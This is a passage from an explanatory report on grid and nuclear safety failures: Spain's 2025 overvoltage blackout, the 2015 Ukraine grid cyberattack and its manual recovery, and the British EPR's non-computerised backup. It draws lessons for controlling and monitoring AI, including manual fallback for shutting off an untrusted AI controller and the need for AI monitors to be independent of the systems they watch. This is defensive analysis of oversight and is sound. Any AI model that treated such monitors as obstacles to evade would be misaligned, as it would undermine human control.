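Overvoltage relays protect a plant's equipment from being destroyed by excessive voltage, but Spain's rules left them little margin. The 400 kV network could run at up to 435 kV in some circumstances, compared with 420 kV elsewhere in Europe, and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. In Intereconomía's *Red Eléctrica, responsable de control de tensión, según la Aelec* (2025), the utilities complain that this leaves a margin of 5 kV, about the size of a measurement error, while plants in neighbouring countries have 20 kV. Red Eléctrica answers that Spanish regulations have set the limit at 435 kV since at least 1998, and that a 420 kV limit would multiply the cost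 of keeping voltage in range, with no guarantee of success using existing equipment.

Many relays did not even follow these rules. The panel found some with thresholds below the legal minimum, and others that tripped instantly instead of waiting to see whether a spike would pass. Some measured voltage inside the plant or on the far side of a transformer, where it can be high while the transmission network looks normal. Each relay protected its own equipment regardless of the effect on the grid. When voltage was high, the relays automatically disconnected plants that had been helping to hold it down by absorbing reactive power.

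Automatic load shedding, the last line of defence, could not stop the collapse either, although it operated as designed in both countries after the loss of generation. Cutting demand restores frequency, but it also lightens the load on the lines, which raises voltage. Voltage in Spain was already too high, whereas in Ohio in 2003 it was too low and a rise would have helped. Load shedding can also disconnect solar panels along with the customers around them, which reduces the benefit to frequency.

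All of this was fixed automation doing what people had set it to do. It is still relevant to AI, because any fast controller can be dangerous if its designers gave it the wrong objective or considered only one kind of emergency. The errors here were in settings that engineers had chosen long before, when they had plenty of time to check them.

### The time budget when frequency falls

The voltage collapse in Spain was unusual. Grid engineers are more familiar with a sudden loss of generation that makes frequency fall, and for that case a short calculation gives the time available to respond.

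The inertia constant, H, is the energy stored in the generators' spinning rotors divided by the generators' rated power. If H is 3 seconds, the rotors hold as much energy as the generators produce in 3 seconds at full output.

Suppose a fault suddenly removes 10% of generation while demand stays the same. The rotors make up the difference from their stored energy, so they lose 0.1 ÷ 3, or about 3.3% of it, each second. Energy depends on the square of speed, which means that a small percentage loss of energy slows the rotors by half that percentage. They therefore slow by about 1.67% a second, and frequency falls with them. In general:

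rate of fall = lost share of generation × nominal frequency ÷ (2 × H)

With a nominal frequency of 50 Hz, this gives 0.1 × 50 ÷ 6 = 0.83 Hz per second. In continental Europe, load shedding usually starts at 49 Hz. Frequency would take 1 ÷ 0.83 = 1.2 seconds to fall that 1 Hz.

| Lost share of generation | Inertia constant | Rate of fall | Time to 49 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 s | 0.21 Hz/s | 4.8 s |
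| 10% | 6 s | 0.42 Hz/s | 2.4 s |
| 10% | 3 s | 0.83 Hz/s | 1.2 s |
| 10% | 2 s | 1.25 Hz/s | 0.8 s |
| 20% | 3 s | 1.67 Hz/s | 0.6 s |

The formula leaves out the response of governors and the tendency of motors to draw less power as they slow, both of which give the grid more time. Even so, the time is far too short for a person to read an alarm, let alone approve a response.

It is also too short for much of the software in a control room. SCADA polls only every few seconds, so in the 1.2-second case frequency could fall below 49 Hz before the control centre received a new reading. An AI that relied on SCADA would face the same delay as the operator. Any system that acts in time needs its own fast measurements and generally has to be close to the equipment it controls.

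Doubling the inertia constant H doubles the time the frequency takes to fall to 49 Hz, but more inertia would not have prevented the Iberian blackout. When the panel simulated significantly higher inertia, Spain and Portugal still lost synchronism because voltage control had already failed.

### Why the missing speed did not require AI

Most of the devices that could have acted in time are familiar. A generator's voltage regulator compares the voltage at the generator's terminals with a target and, if the voltage is too high, makes the generator absorb more reactive power. It works without a forecast or a message from the control centre. STATCOMs do a similar job with power electronics. Swissinfo's *Expertos europeos recomiendan medidas de control de voltaje* quotes ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, saying that none of this is high technology and that everything the panel recommended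 could be done tomorrow.

An AI controller could in principle react just as quickly, and might coordinate many devices better than separate regulators do. But a model trained on the grid's history would have had no example of an overvoltage collapse to learn from, because Europe had never had one. Its developers would have had to anticipate one and simulate it. Engineers who anticipated one could more simply have corrected the relay settings and asked solar farms to control voltage.

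The first oscillation that day came from converters, which also act quickly, so adding more fast regulators without studying how they affect one another could create new problems.

Software that only warns or advises would have been more useful earlier in the day. According to pv magazine, operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying. An isolated monitor could have shown them that gap.

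Albustami and Taha propose a more ambitious tool. For each event that might happen next, such as a plant tripping or an operator reconnecting a line, it calculates the voltage that every overvoltage relay would measure over the following seconds. It then predicts which relays would trip and looks for the cheapest fast action that would prevent those trips. Standard N-1 checks examine the transmission network only after it has settled, and they ignore voltages inside the plants. The tool uses a physical model of the grid and no machine learning.

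In tests on four standard test grids and a simulated network of 2,000 nodes that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that led to a further trip within the relays' reaction time. No plant it classed as safe tripped in that period. These are good results, but they come from simulation. A real operator would need accurate settings for thousands of relays, and the panel found that many settings in Spain did not match the rules. The method sensibly marks plants with missing data as uncertain rather than safe, but poor records might leave operators with a long list of uncertain plants.

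Used this way, the software would alert operators at 12:25 that the grid had become fragile, when they still had several minutes to connect reactors or bring in other support, but it would be of little use at 12:33:16.

### What Spain has changed

The first change was to run more conventional power stations, and since the blackout Red Eléctrica has kept extra gas and nuclear plants available under what it calls reinforced operation. El Español's *Red Eléctrica y el blindaje para evitar apagones* (2026) puts the cost of all such security-related changes to the market's schedule at €3.77 billion in 2025, up 49% on the year before. Red Eléctrica attributes €666 million to reinforced operation. More solar and wind power also goes to waste because the conventional plants take its place.

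The second was to let renewable plants control voltage. Red Eléctrica had identified this gap before the blackout and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules. The regulator approved them on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout. From 17 March 2026, qualified plants followed targets that Red Eléctrica sends in real time, instead of holding a fixed power factor. Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*, reports that plants totalling 15,000 MW had qualified by the end of October, out of a possible 32,500 MW. They do not all provide the service continuously, but the regulator has already seen less use of gas plants for voltage problems.

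Low pay may slow renewable plants' move into voltage control. infoLibre's *Las plantas fotovoltaicas comienzan ya a regular la tensión de la red* reports that these plants receive €1 for each MVAr they absorb or supply for an hour. The solar industry's association calculates that gas plants get over €100 for the same service, and says that €1 does not cover its members' costs at night.

New equipment will take longer. In May 2026 the government opened consultation on a €607 million amendment to the grid plan, described in Libertad Digital's *Red Eléctrica, que no asume culpas por el apagón, pide 607 millones* (2026). It would add 28 shunt reactors, renew four more, and install four advanced STATCOMs, which also help to damp oscillations. Red Eléctrica estimates that the reactors would save over €250 million a year and the STATCOMs over €150 million, mainly by reducing the need for gas plants.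 The additional reactors will help most if they can be connected quickly.

Restoring power after a collapse still depends heavily on people. In 2025 several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid from local power stations failed, so operators had to bring power in from neighbouring areas. Telephone systems also failed at some distribution companies and generators. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the regulator told Red Eléctrica to exercise more control over the stations responsible for restarting the grid, and warned that nobody had tested the full restoration process.

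## Ukraine in 2015 and the case for manual and analogue backup

On 23 December 2015, at about 3:30 p.m., a cyberattack began cutting off substations at three Ukrainian electricity companies, and around 225,000 customers lost power. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that experts widely described it as the first known power outage caused by a cyberattack, and that Ukraine's security service blamed Russia. Unlike the Ohio operators in 2003, who had working controls but got no alarms, the Ukrainian operators could see that something was badly wrong but had lost control of the equipment. They restored power by sending people to the substations.

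The recovery from the attack is the best-known example of a manual fallback that worked. The attack did not involve AI, but a utility would need much the same fallback if it had to shut off an AI system it no longer trusted.

### What the companies lost

Attackers hit three Ukrainian power distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a cybersecurity training institute. The companies, Prykarpattyaoblenergo, Kyivoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo, carry power from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses in their regions. Kyivoblenergo alone lost 30 substations for three hours.

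The attack also did lasting damage to the companies' computers. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, describe wiped computers, operators locked out of their workstations, and a critical control centre without backup power. Devices that translated data from the substation equipment stopped working permanently, and a flood of calls jammed one company's telephone lines.

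Power returned within six hours in most places, but restoring normal remote control took far longer. US investigators reported two months later that the companies were still running their networks under constraints. According to Sobczak and Behr, the hardest-hit companies spent months in "manual mode" because they could not trust their networks.

Conditions at the time made the outage somewhat easier to withstand. Daytime temperatures in much of the country rose above 10 °C, while the December average in Kyiv is about −2 °C. Hospitals and key government buildings had backup generators, and many customers were used to losing power. E-ISAC and SANS rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage reached a small share of the country's consumers and lasted only hours.

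### Closing breakers by hand

According to Fairley's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids*, the companies sent engineers to the substations to operate the switches by hand. Insurance Journal reported that the companies also disconnected infected workstations and servers from the grid. Otherwise, an intruder could have reopened a breaker once the crew left.

At a typical substation, the crew usually starts by turning a selector on the breaker from "remote" to "local", so that it no longer responds to commands from the control centre. They then find out why the breaker is open, because closing it onto a damaged line could injure someone or wreck equipment. If the line is sound, they close the breaker from its own cabinet. Many breakers close using a spring, which a motor normally winds but a person can wind with a crank. The crew then reads the voltage and current off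 local meters and reports them to the dispatcher by telephone.

The dispatcher decides the order in which crews reconnect customers. When power returns after several hours, heaters and refrigerators all start at once, and a circuit can draw much more than its usual load. Reconnecting every circuit at the same time could overload the network and trip it again.

Ukraine had two advantages. The devices that the attack ruined carried data, not power, so the lines and transformers were ready for use. The attack also hit only the distribution companies, so the high-voltage grid above them stayed live and crews could draw on it as soon as they closed a breaker. Spain's operators had a much harder job in 2025 because their whole grid had lost power.

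The speed of manual restoration depends largely on how many crews are available and how far they have to drive. Suppose a company has 30 substations to visit, and each visit takes 30 minutes of travel and 15 minutes of work. One crew would need 22.5 hours. Eight crews would make at most four visits each and finish in three hours. If each drive took 90 minutes, the same eight crews would need seven hours. Staff within reach therefore matter as much as switches that work by hand.

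Crews also need a way to talk to the dispatcher. Prykarpattyaoblenergo had to ask its customers to stop calling while staff worked out what was happening. E-ISAC and SANS advise utilities to set up alternative communications for this reason. Someone also has to remember the manual procedure, which is less likely if nobody at the company has closed a breaker by hand for ten years.

### Whether light automation explains the quick recovery

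Fairley attributes the short outage to the grid's "relatively shallow level of digital automation". The US Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources similarly states in its report *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) that the attack could have been worse, and that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did.

E-ISAC and SANS, by contrast, considered the three companies particularly interesting targets because their distribution systems were highly automated, which made it possible to open breakers remotely at many substations. This outage could not have happened on a grid with no remote control.

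The two accounts are compatible if the companies had added remote control while keeping the ability to operate manually. A utility that adds remote control to an old substation becomes easier to attack, but it can still recover by hand as long as it keeps the local controls and the field staff. If it later removes either, it loses that ability. The level of automation would then be a poor guide to recovery time, and it would be more useful to ask whether the utility can still operate by hand.

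Light automation probably helped shorten the outage, but it is unclear by how much. The live high-voltage grid, the undamaged lines and the outage's modest size would also have shortened it, and there is no similar attack on a more automated utility to compare it with.

### Four different ways to limit digital control

Two months before the attack, three American grid-security specialists called for utilities to isolate their most critical equipment from increasingly complex control networks. They were Michael Assante, Tim Roxey of NERC, and Andrew Bochman of Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre. In a passage that Fairley quotes, they wrote, "We must prepare for adversaries equipped to gain access to our most critical systems." Assante later co-wrote the E-ISAC and SANS report on Ukraine.

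People often run together several measures under the heading of "going analogue" or "going manual". Fairley distinguishes four, and they protect against different things.

| Measure | On an ordinary day | If an attacker takes over the control network | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual backup | Computers control the equipment | The attacker can cause an outage, and crews then repair it | Crews, drills and local controls that are rarely needed |
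| Equipment kept permanently manual | A person operates it on site | The attacker cannot operate it from a distance | Slower work every day |
| Digital controls never installed | Analogue controls run it, often automatically | The attacker finds no software in it to change | Less data and fewer functions |
| Non-programmable blocking device | Computers control the equipment | The attacker can send any command except the blocked one | A separate device for each danger, and a site visit for every change |

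Manual backup did not prevent the outage in Ukraine, but it made it short. Keeping a switch permanently manual would have prevented its part of the outage, but someone would have had to go out whenever it needed to move. Equipment without digital controls can still work automatically. An old electromechanical relay, for example, trips a breaker without software or a human operator. Most nuclear plants still used analogue controls when Fairley wrote in 2019, and Britain's EPR reactor design has digital controls but adds a safety backup without computers.

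Attackers can visit a substation with manual equipment, but forcing them to travel to each site helps even if the fence is not very good, because it makes it harder to disable many substations at once. At a US Senate hearing in July 2016, printed as the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *S. 3018, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2017), Duane Highley, who ran an Arkansas electricity cooperative, discussed a 2013 attack with firearms on a substation at Metcalf, California. He testified that it destroyed nine transformers but that no customer lost power, because the grid had enough spare routes. The N-1 rule covers only a single loss, whereas the remote attack in Ukraine caused the loss of dozens of substations within half an hour.

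The same measures would limit the harm from a faulty AI controller. Staff could use manual backup to recover after a bad command took effect, and a switch that can only be operated by hand would never receive the command.

### A box that blocks one dangerous command

Roxey, who has since retired from NERC, built a prototype of the fourth measure. It guards against connecting a large rotating machine, such as a generator or pump, to the grid while the two are out of sync.

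On both sides of an open switch the voltage rises and falls in a wave. If the two waves line up, there is almost no voltage across the switch and it can close safely. If they are the same size, V, but one lags the other by an angle δ, the peak voltage across the switch is

2 × V × sin(δ ÷ 2)

At 10 degrees this is about 17% of V. At 60 degrees it equals V, and at 180 degrees, when the waves are exactly opposed, it is twice V. Closing the switch at a large angle sends a surge of current through the machine and wrenches the heavy rotor towards alignment with the grid. Assante led a $2 million experiment at INL, the Aurora Generator Test, in which a generator thrown out of step this way smoked and threw off parts. Fairley calls it the first demonstration that remote signals could destroy an industrial machine.

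Roxey's box is about the size of two packs of cards and sits between the control system and the switch. A simple circuit monitors the grid's alternating current and blocks any command that would connect the machine out of step. Other commands pass through. Power stations have long used relays that check alignment before a switch closes, but many modern relays are programmable. Roxey's box has no network connection and can't be reprogrammed, so anyone who wants to change its behaviour has to go to the site and handle it. It blocks a bad command whether it comes from an intruder, a tired operator or a piece of software.

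This protection complements manual backup, because crews can close a breaker within hours but cannot repair a wrecked machine that quickly. Fairley gives the example of a city's big drinking-water pumps, whose destruction could put a large population at risk for weeks or months.

The approach works for only a limited set of dangers. Connecting a machine badly out of step is always wrong, and a circuit beside the machine can measure whether it is about to happen. But operators open breakers every day for maintenance, and whether opening one is harmful depends on what the rest of the grid is doing, which a small box cannot measure. So Roxey's device would not have stopped the Ukrainian outage. A device that nobody can reprogram will also keep a wrong setting until someone visits it, and engineers do get settings wrong, as they did with the relays in Spain.

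### What the US law asked for and what it produced

Senator Angus King of Maine took up the three specialists' idea. He and three other senators, including Jim Risch of Idaho, introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in June 2016. The Office of Senator Jim Risch (2016) described the bill's aim as replacing key computer-connected devices with "analog and human-operated systems". King told the Senate hearing that he wanted to put analogue equipment and human intervention only at certain critical points, not to dumb down the whole grid. He compared this to the US Navy's decision to teach navigation by the stars again, because a sextant can't be hacked.

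The bill took three and a half years to pass. Congress enacted it in December 2019 as part of that year's defence authorisation act. It set up a two-year research programme that companies could join voluntarily, but it gave federal agencies no new power to regulate. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources put the authorised spending in the 2019 bill at $11.5 million.

Most of the results came out in 2022. The Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force Shares Jointly-Developed Work Portfolio* (2022) describes the work of experts from 35 organisations. They defined 20 categories of weakness in industrial control systems, designed a model layout for OT networks in the electricity sector, and built a searchable guide to more than 75 security standards. They also wrote a national strategy for *cyber-informed engineering*, which means designing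 physical systems so that a successful cyberattack does less harm. The announced results include no trial of analogue or hand-operated controls, although these had been the bill's selling point.

INL developed the underlying idea further in a separate programme, *consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering*. Engineers start by assuming that a skilled attacker will eventually get into the network. They choose the few outcomes that must never happen and map the systems those outcomes depend on. Then they work out what an attacker would need to cause each outcome, and either remove the digital route or block it with a physical barrier such as Roxey's box.

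In an article for INL, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, Oberhaus (2025) reports that the programme grew from $300,000 of the laboratory's own money in 2016 to more than $40 million in federal funds since 2018. Its first trial was with the utility Florida Power and Light. More recently, INL worked with a large natural gas company to see how an attacker could cut off fuel to power stations. The team started with thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices, few enough that a company can afford to protect them with physical safeguards.

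INL reports that by mid-2025 it had carried out more than 35 training and security projects with utilities and military sites and had licensed the method to 11 companies. These figures measure how widely people use the method, not how many attacks it has stopped.

Idaho National Laboratory has continued this work. Its *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* (2025) offers state governments checklists and ways to work with utilities. The laboratory has also compiled a database of *engineered controls*, with a dataset from January 2026. The accompanying report, *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, defines these as controls that act at the physical and algorithmic levels to prevent or limit unacceptable consequences, which is broad enough to include software. Ten years after the first bill, protecting a few critical points has become established engineering advice, but the analogue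 and hand-operated equipment that the senators first promoted is only one option among several.

### What manual fallback costs, and whether an automated grid could use it

Distance is a bigger problem in much of the United States than the example of eight crews suggests. Highley told the Senate hearing that electricity cooperatives serve 42 million people across three quarters of the country's land. A rural cooperative may have a few crews, and its furthest substations may be several hours' drive apart. A storm or an attack that hit several companies at once would keep neighbouring crews from helping.

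Crews can restore power with one visit to each substation, but running the grid by hand may mean keeping people there. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and about five people once holidays and illness are included. A company that had to staff 30 substations continuously would need around 150 people, most of whom it would not normally employ.

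Dispatchers would also know much less about the state of the grid. If one dispatcher telephones 30 substations and each call takes two minutes, a full round of readings takes an hour, whereas SCADA normally takes a few seconds. In 2003, operators had 30 minutes to respond to the loss of a line, and a dispatcher with hour-old readings might not discover the loss in that time. Ukraine's companies could tolerate this delay partly because they ran local networks, where one undetected fault affects a limited number of customers, while on a high-voltage grid it could start a cascade of failures.

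Drills take crews away from maintenance, and practising on live equipment could cause an outage. But a company that doesn't hold drills may find out during an emergency that a crank is missing or that only retired staff know the switching order. Utilities also have to pay for spare parts. E-ISAC and SANS advise them to consider how many spare communication and control devices they would need, since how long they must operate manually depends on how soon they can replace the ruined ones.

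Small generators are the hardest problem. Utility Dive notes that they give attackers more points of entry. They are also too numerous for crews to switch by hand. A 1,000 MW power station has one control room and staff on site. Replacing its capacity with 5-kilowatt rooftop solar systems would take 200,000 of them, and a crew that visited 20 a day would need 10,000 working days to reach them all.

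Each of these systems needs a built-in fallback, a safe local mode that responds to the voltage and frequency at its own terminals when messages stop arriving or become suspect. This mode is fixed automation, and the same wrong setting in thousands of devices would be a common-cause failure, as in Spain. Small generators could also help with recovery. At the Senate hearing, Patricia Hoffman of the Department of Energy pointed to microgrids, local networks that can separate from the main grid and run on their own generators, but said their controls need protection too.

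Brent Stacey of INL supported the bill but told the senators that bringing back manual control on a large scale was "simply not feasible", because automation was already embedded throughout the infrastructure. Robin Manning of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, argued that utilities had added complexity on purpose and that it had made the grid more reliable. Removing that complexity would protect against a rare attack but bring back some of the ordinary failures it prevents.

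Their argument is strong against running a whole modern grid by hand for months, but weaker against keeping enough manual capability to restore power to the substations that feed hospitals, water pumps and telephone exchanges. A highly automated utility could probably restore power to those substations by hand if their breakers still have local controls, crews can reach them, and the grid supplying them is live. The utility can test this by turning off remote control of a few of those substations for a day, ready to turn it back on if needed, and timing how long crews take to reach and operate them.

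## A safety backup without computers in Britain's EPR reactor

The crews who restored power in Ukraine had hours to do it, but a nuclear reactor may need protection within seconds of a fault, so its fallback has to include equipment that acts automatically. The British version of the EPR, a large pressurised-water reactor from the French companies EDF and AREVA, has a backup that performs its safety functions without a computer. The companies added it after nuclear regulators objected to how much the original design relied on software.

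The software included no AI, but the regulators had to determine how much safety a second computer adds when it backs up the first, a question that also arises with AI monitors.

### What the regulators objected to

A reactor's control systems run it under normal conditions, and its safety systems take over in abnormal ones. In the original EPR design, two families of computer equipment did most of both jobs. Teleperm XS ran the main protection system. According to EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report*, this system can drop the control rods to stop the nuclear reaction, inject cooling water, add boron (which absorbs neutrons) and start the emergency feedwater supply. SPPA-T2000 ran everyday controls, the operators' screens and a second set of protective functions.

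Britain's nuclear regulator, then part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), called the design overly complex in a letter of 16 April 2009, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture*. The same company had originally developed both computer families, and there were many connections between them.

Nuclear engineers sort equipment into classes, and Class 1 has to meet the strictest standards. In Britain, a Class 1 safety system normally sends data to lower-class systems but accepts nothing back. The EPR's protection system, however, accepted signals from the Class 3 system behind the operators' screens. These signals, called "permissives", enable or disable a protective function depending on the state of the plant. A fault in the Class 3 system could in principle have interfered with the protection system. The control room also had no Class 1 displays or manual controls.

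HSE did not believe the reliability figures either. EDF and AREVA claimed that the main protection system would fail no more than once in every 100,000 times the plant needed it, and that SPPA-T2000 would fail no more than once in 10,000. Together, these figures implied that both systems would fail only once in a billion times. Nuclear standards normally allow a claim of no better than 1 in 10,000 for a single computer-based system. At Sizewell B, an older British reactor that backs up its computerised protection with a hardware-based system, the combined claim was 1 in 10 million. EDF and AREVA were claiming to do a hundred times better with two computer-based systems. They could not easily lower these claims, because more credible figures would have pushed the EPR's estimated risk close to or past HSE's limits.

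The British, French and Finnish regulators made the dispute public on 2 November 2009. ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009), which the French regulator published on behalf of all three, explains that a safety system that protects against the failure of a control system should not fail together with it. The original EPR did not meet this principle because the two systems were heavily interconnected. AREVA replied the same day, in *Communication from nuclear safety authorities* (2009), that nobody had called the reactor's safety into question. The two statements are compatible because the regulators had not identified a particular accident that the design would cause, although it lacked the independence that its safety figures assumed.

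### Why a second copy adds so little

*Redundancy* means having more than one piece of equipment that can do a job. *Independence* means that one piece's failure does not cause another to fail. *Diversity* means that the pieces differ in kind, such as in their technology, their designers or what they measure, so they are unlikely to contain the same mistake. Two identical pumps in separate buildings with separate power supplies are redundant and largely independent, because a fire in one building leaves the other pump running. But they are not diverse, so a faulty batch of seals could stop both.

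Engineers often estimate the effect of shared faults with the *beta-factor model*. Let p be the probability that one channel, the chain of equipment from sensor to command, fails when needed. Let β be the share of those failures that affect every channel at once. For two channels:

probability that both fail = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

Here β × p covers the shared failures, and the squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Suppose p is 0.001. If the channels share no failures, both fail together once in a million demands. If they share 10% of failures, the probability that both fail is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1 in 10,000. That is about a hundred times as likely as with no shared failures, and nearly all of the risk comes from the shared faults.

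More copies barely help, as this table for a system that fails only if every channel fails shows:

| Number of channels | No shared failures | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

For software errors, β can be close to 1. Mechanical parts wear out at different times, but two copies of a program contain the same errors from the start and, given the same inputs, will usually fail at the same moment. The pair then fails about as often as a single copy. FirstEnergy's backup alarm server failed for this reason in 2003.

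The main weakness of the model is that β is hard to estimate. Shared failures are rare, so engineers have few to count and often have to rely on judgement.

Testing can support a modest reliability claim but not an extreme one. In its *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over from HSE's nuclear directorate in 2011, describes a plan for 50,000 tests of the main protection system. These would include a run of 46,500 on one of the plant's four divisions, each with its own equipment. If the system failed once in 10,000 demands, it would have only about a 1% chance of passing 46,500 representative tests without a failure, so a clean run would be good evidence for a claim of 1 in 10,000. By the same arithmetic, a claim of one in a billion would need more than four billion tests.

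### The system the designers added

EDF and AREVA agreed to lower their claims for the two computer families and to add a third line of protection, the Non-Computerised Safety System (NCSS). It protects the reactor if both families fail completely.

| System | Original claim (failures per demand) | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection system (Teleperm XS) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
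| Second computer family (SPPA-T2000) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| NCSS | – | 1 in 1,000 |

The revised claims also multiply to one in a billion. The designers had replaced two figures that HSE thought almost impossible to prove with three more believable ones. But the combined figure is still valid only if the three systems do not share faults, so the safety case now depends even more on keeping them separate.

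The NCSS has a set of equipment in each of the four divisions. For every automatic function, the designers specified what the system measures, the limit that triggers it, the action it takes and the faults it covers. The automatic actions bring the plant to a controlled state, and manual actions help keep it safe in the long term. This kind of protection doesn't need software. For example, the EPR starts its emergency feedwater when the water level in a steam generator falls too low, and a simple circuit can compare a level reading with a fixed limit and send a start command.

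The NCSS acts when at least two of its four sets detect a need, so one faulty set cannot start an action alone or stop the other three from starting one.

The backup system's hardware platform, UNICORN, carries out the safety functions with a mixture of analogue and digital electronics. It uses computerised parts only to report its status and log data.

Operators can also use the NCSS by hand, through wires that run directly to the switchgear powering pumps and other equipment. The design relies on them to do this only after 30 minutes, so anything the plant needs sooner has to happen automatically.

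### What operators can read and do without the computers

Operators normally run the plant from four computer workstations in the main control room. If the workstations fail, operators can bring the reactor to a safe shutdown from a panel called the Safety Information and Control System (SICS), which has push buttons, indicator lights, analogue displays and recorders. Another console has hardwired controls for tripping the reactor. A remote shutdown station also has computer workstations, so it is mainly a backup in case the control room becomes uninhabitable.

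The displays on the SICS panel are always live, but its controls do nothing until an operator turns a changeover switch. ONR asked why the controls could not stay live too, as they do in the Finnish and American versions of the EPR. EDF and AREVA replied that nothing in the design prevented it, but they preferred to have only one set of controls active at a time. ONR's human-factors specialists accepted this.

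A panel without computers can still depend on a computer for its data. When ONR asked for better sources for some SICS readings, EDF and AREVA said that the temperatures of the water entering and leaving the reactor could come from the main protection system. That system is Class 1 equipment, but it is a computer, and unless the panel had another source, a failure of the system could remove the readings when operators needed them. ONR raised a similar concern that operators might be able to see the status of the NCSS only on the workstations. The designers confirmed that it would also appear on the SICS panel.

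### How separate the systems really are

The clearest improvement was that the main protection system now sends data to lower-class systems but receives none from them over the network. A few hardwired signals still enter the protection system, and EDF and AREVA had to show that none could disturb it. Electrical isolation and physical separation between divisions limit the spread of other faults.

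The systems still share equipment at both ends. At the sensor end, EDF and AREVA considered giving each of the three lines of protection its own sensors, but chose to let the NCSS share sensors and signal-processing electronics with the SPPA-T2000 protection functions because the risk was within limits in a preliminary calculation. ONR required them to confirm this before pouring the concrete for the main safety buildings, since extra sensors might change the layout.

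Separate sensors are not enough if they all measure the same thing. ONR found that many protective actions, in all of the safety systems, depended on a single plant parameter. EDF and AREVA answered that most of these cases had no suitable alternative, but they agreed to use instruments that work on different physical principles where practicable. For instance, one gauge might measure pressure by the stretching of a metal strip and another by the movement of a core inside a coil.

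Priority modules receive commands from different systems and select which one reaches a pump or valve. These modules contain no software, and the designers specified two different types to guard against a shared defect.

Two types of equipment help only if the designers arrange them well. For some functions, EDF and AREVA had put one type of signal-processing module in two divisions and another type in the other two. If one type failed in both its divisions while a third division was down for maintenance, only one division would still work, and the protective function would be lost because the vote needs two. ONR's questions led EDF and AREVA to rearrange the modules.

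An analysis by EDF and AREVA also found that the two computer families shared hardware and software components, which the companies agreed to replace or stop using. One submitted drawing showed the output of the NCSS passing through an interface that belonged to SPPA-T2000, and ONR told the companies to resolve the discrepancy.

### What the extra protection costs

The British dispute took nearly four years, from HSE's letter in April 2009 to ONR's closing assessment in March 2013. EDF and AREVA submitted 24 documents about the NCSS alone and still had not finished its detailed design. The changes were only on paper, because British rules required the studies before construction. World Nuclear News noted in *Focus on EPR's systems* that rework was harder in Finland and France, where construction was well advanced.

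Diverse equipment is also more expensive to maintain. Each type needs its own spare parts, test equipment and technicians who understand it, and manufacturers eventually stop making it. The version of SPPA-T2000 in the original British proposal became obsolete during the assessment, so EDF and AREVA had to move to a newer one and redo some of their analysis. Using several technologies makes such problems more frequent but less likely to affect everything at once.

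All of this equipment needs regular testing. ONR found that a few functions of the main protection system missed their reliability targets, and EDF and AREVA proposed to change the design or the testing arrangements, for example by testing more often. More frequent tests shorten the time a fault can go unnoticed, but they also take equipment out of service more often and give technicians more chances to make mistakes.

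If a workstation shows a steam generator 60% full and the panel shows 40%, the cause could be a drifting sensor, a software error or a delay. Operators need to know in advance how to settle such a disagreement. Assuming the worse reading is true would have been a sensible rule for a power line in Ohio, but it is harder to apply to a reactor, where too much water and too little can both be dangerous and the worse reading may not be obvious.

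More protective equipment also means more ways to shut down the reactor by mistake. Voting greatly reduces this risk. Suppose each of four channels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly signaling a trip at a given moment, and their errors are independent. If any one channel could trip the reactor, the chance of a false trip would be about 4 in 1,000. If two channels must signal a trip together, it is about 6 in a million, because there are six possible pairs. But the system then fails in a real emergency if three of the four channels fail to detect it.

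The NCSS's voting module needs electricity to send its command. A power cut should therefore not make the module cause a false trip, but it could prevent a necessary one. ONR told the future operator to assess the consequences.

Despite these costs, the NCSS was a reasonable answer to the problem the regulators had found. Further work could have made the two computer families more reliable, but proving that they had no error in common would have been much harder.

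### A different approach in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also requires designers to address common-cause failures in digital protection systems, but its current policy does not require them to use analogue equipment to do so. A second digital system can be acceptable if it is different enough from the first.

The American approach lets plant operators choose the remedy that fits the risk, and may spare them from maintaining technology that few suppliers still make. But it makes the regulator's judgement difficult, because two digital products can share a chip or code that neither supplier advertises, as Teleperm XS and SPPA-T2000 did. It is easier to show that a simple circuit shares no software error with a computer.

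### What this implies for an AI monitor

The EPR case suggests that an AI monitor adds protection only to the extent that its sensors, software and assumptions differ from those of the system it watches. This is an inference from how regulators treated conventional software, and they have not set such a rule for AI.

An invented example shows how much the sensors matter. Suppose a protection system misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous events, and an AI monitor working from the same sensors misses 1 in 100 of the events that the sensors do reveal. If the two never missed an event for the same reason, both would miss about 1 in 100,000. But suppose bad sensor readings cause 20% of the protection system's misses, and these also blind the monitor. The chance that both miss an event is then

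0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000208

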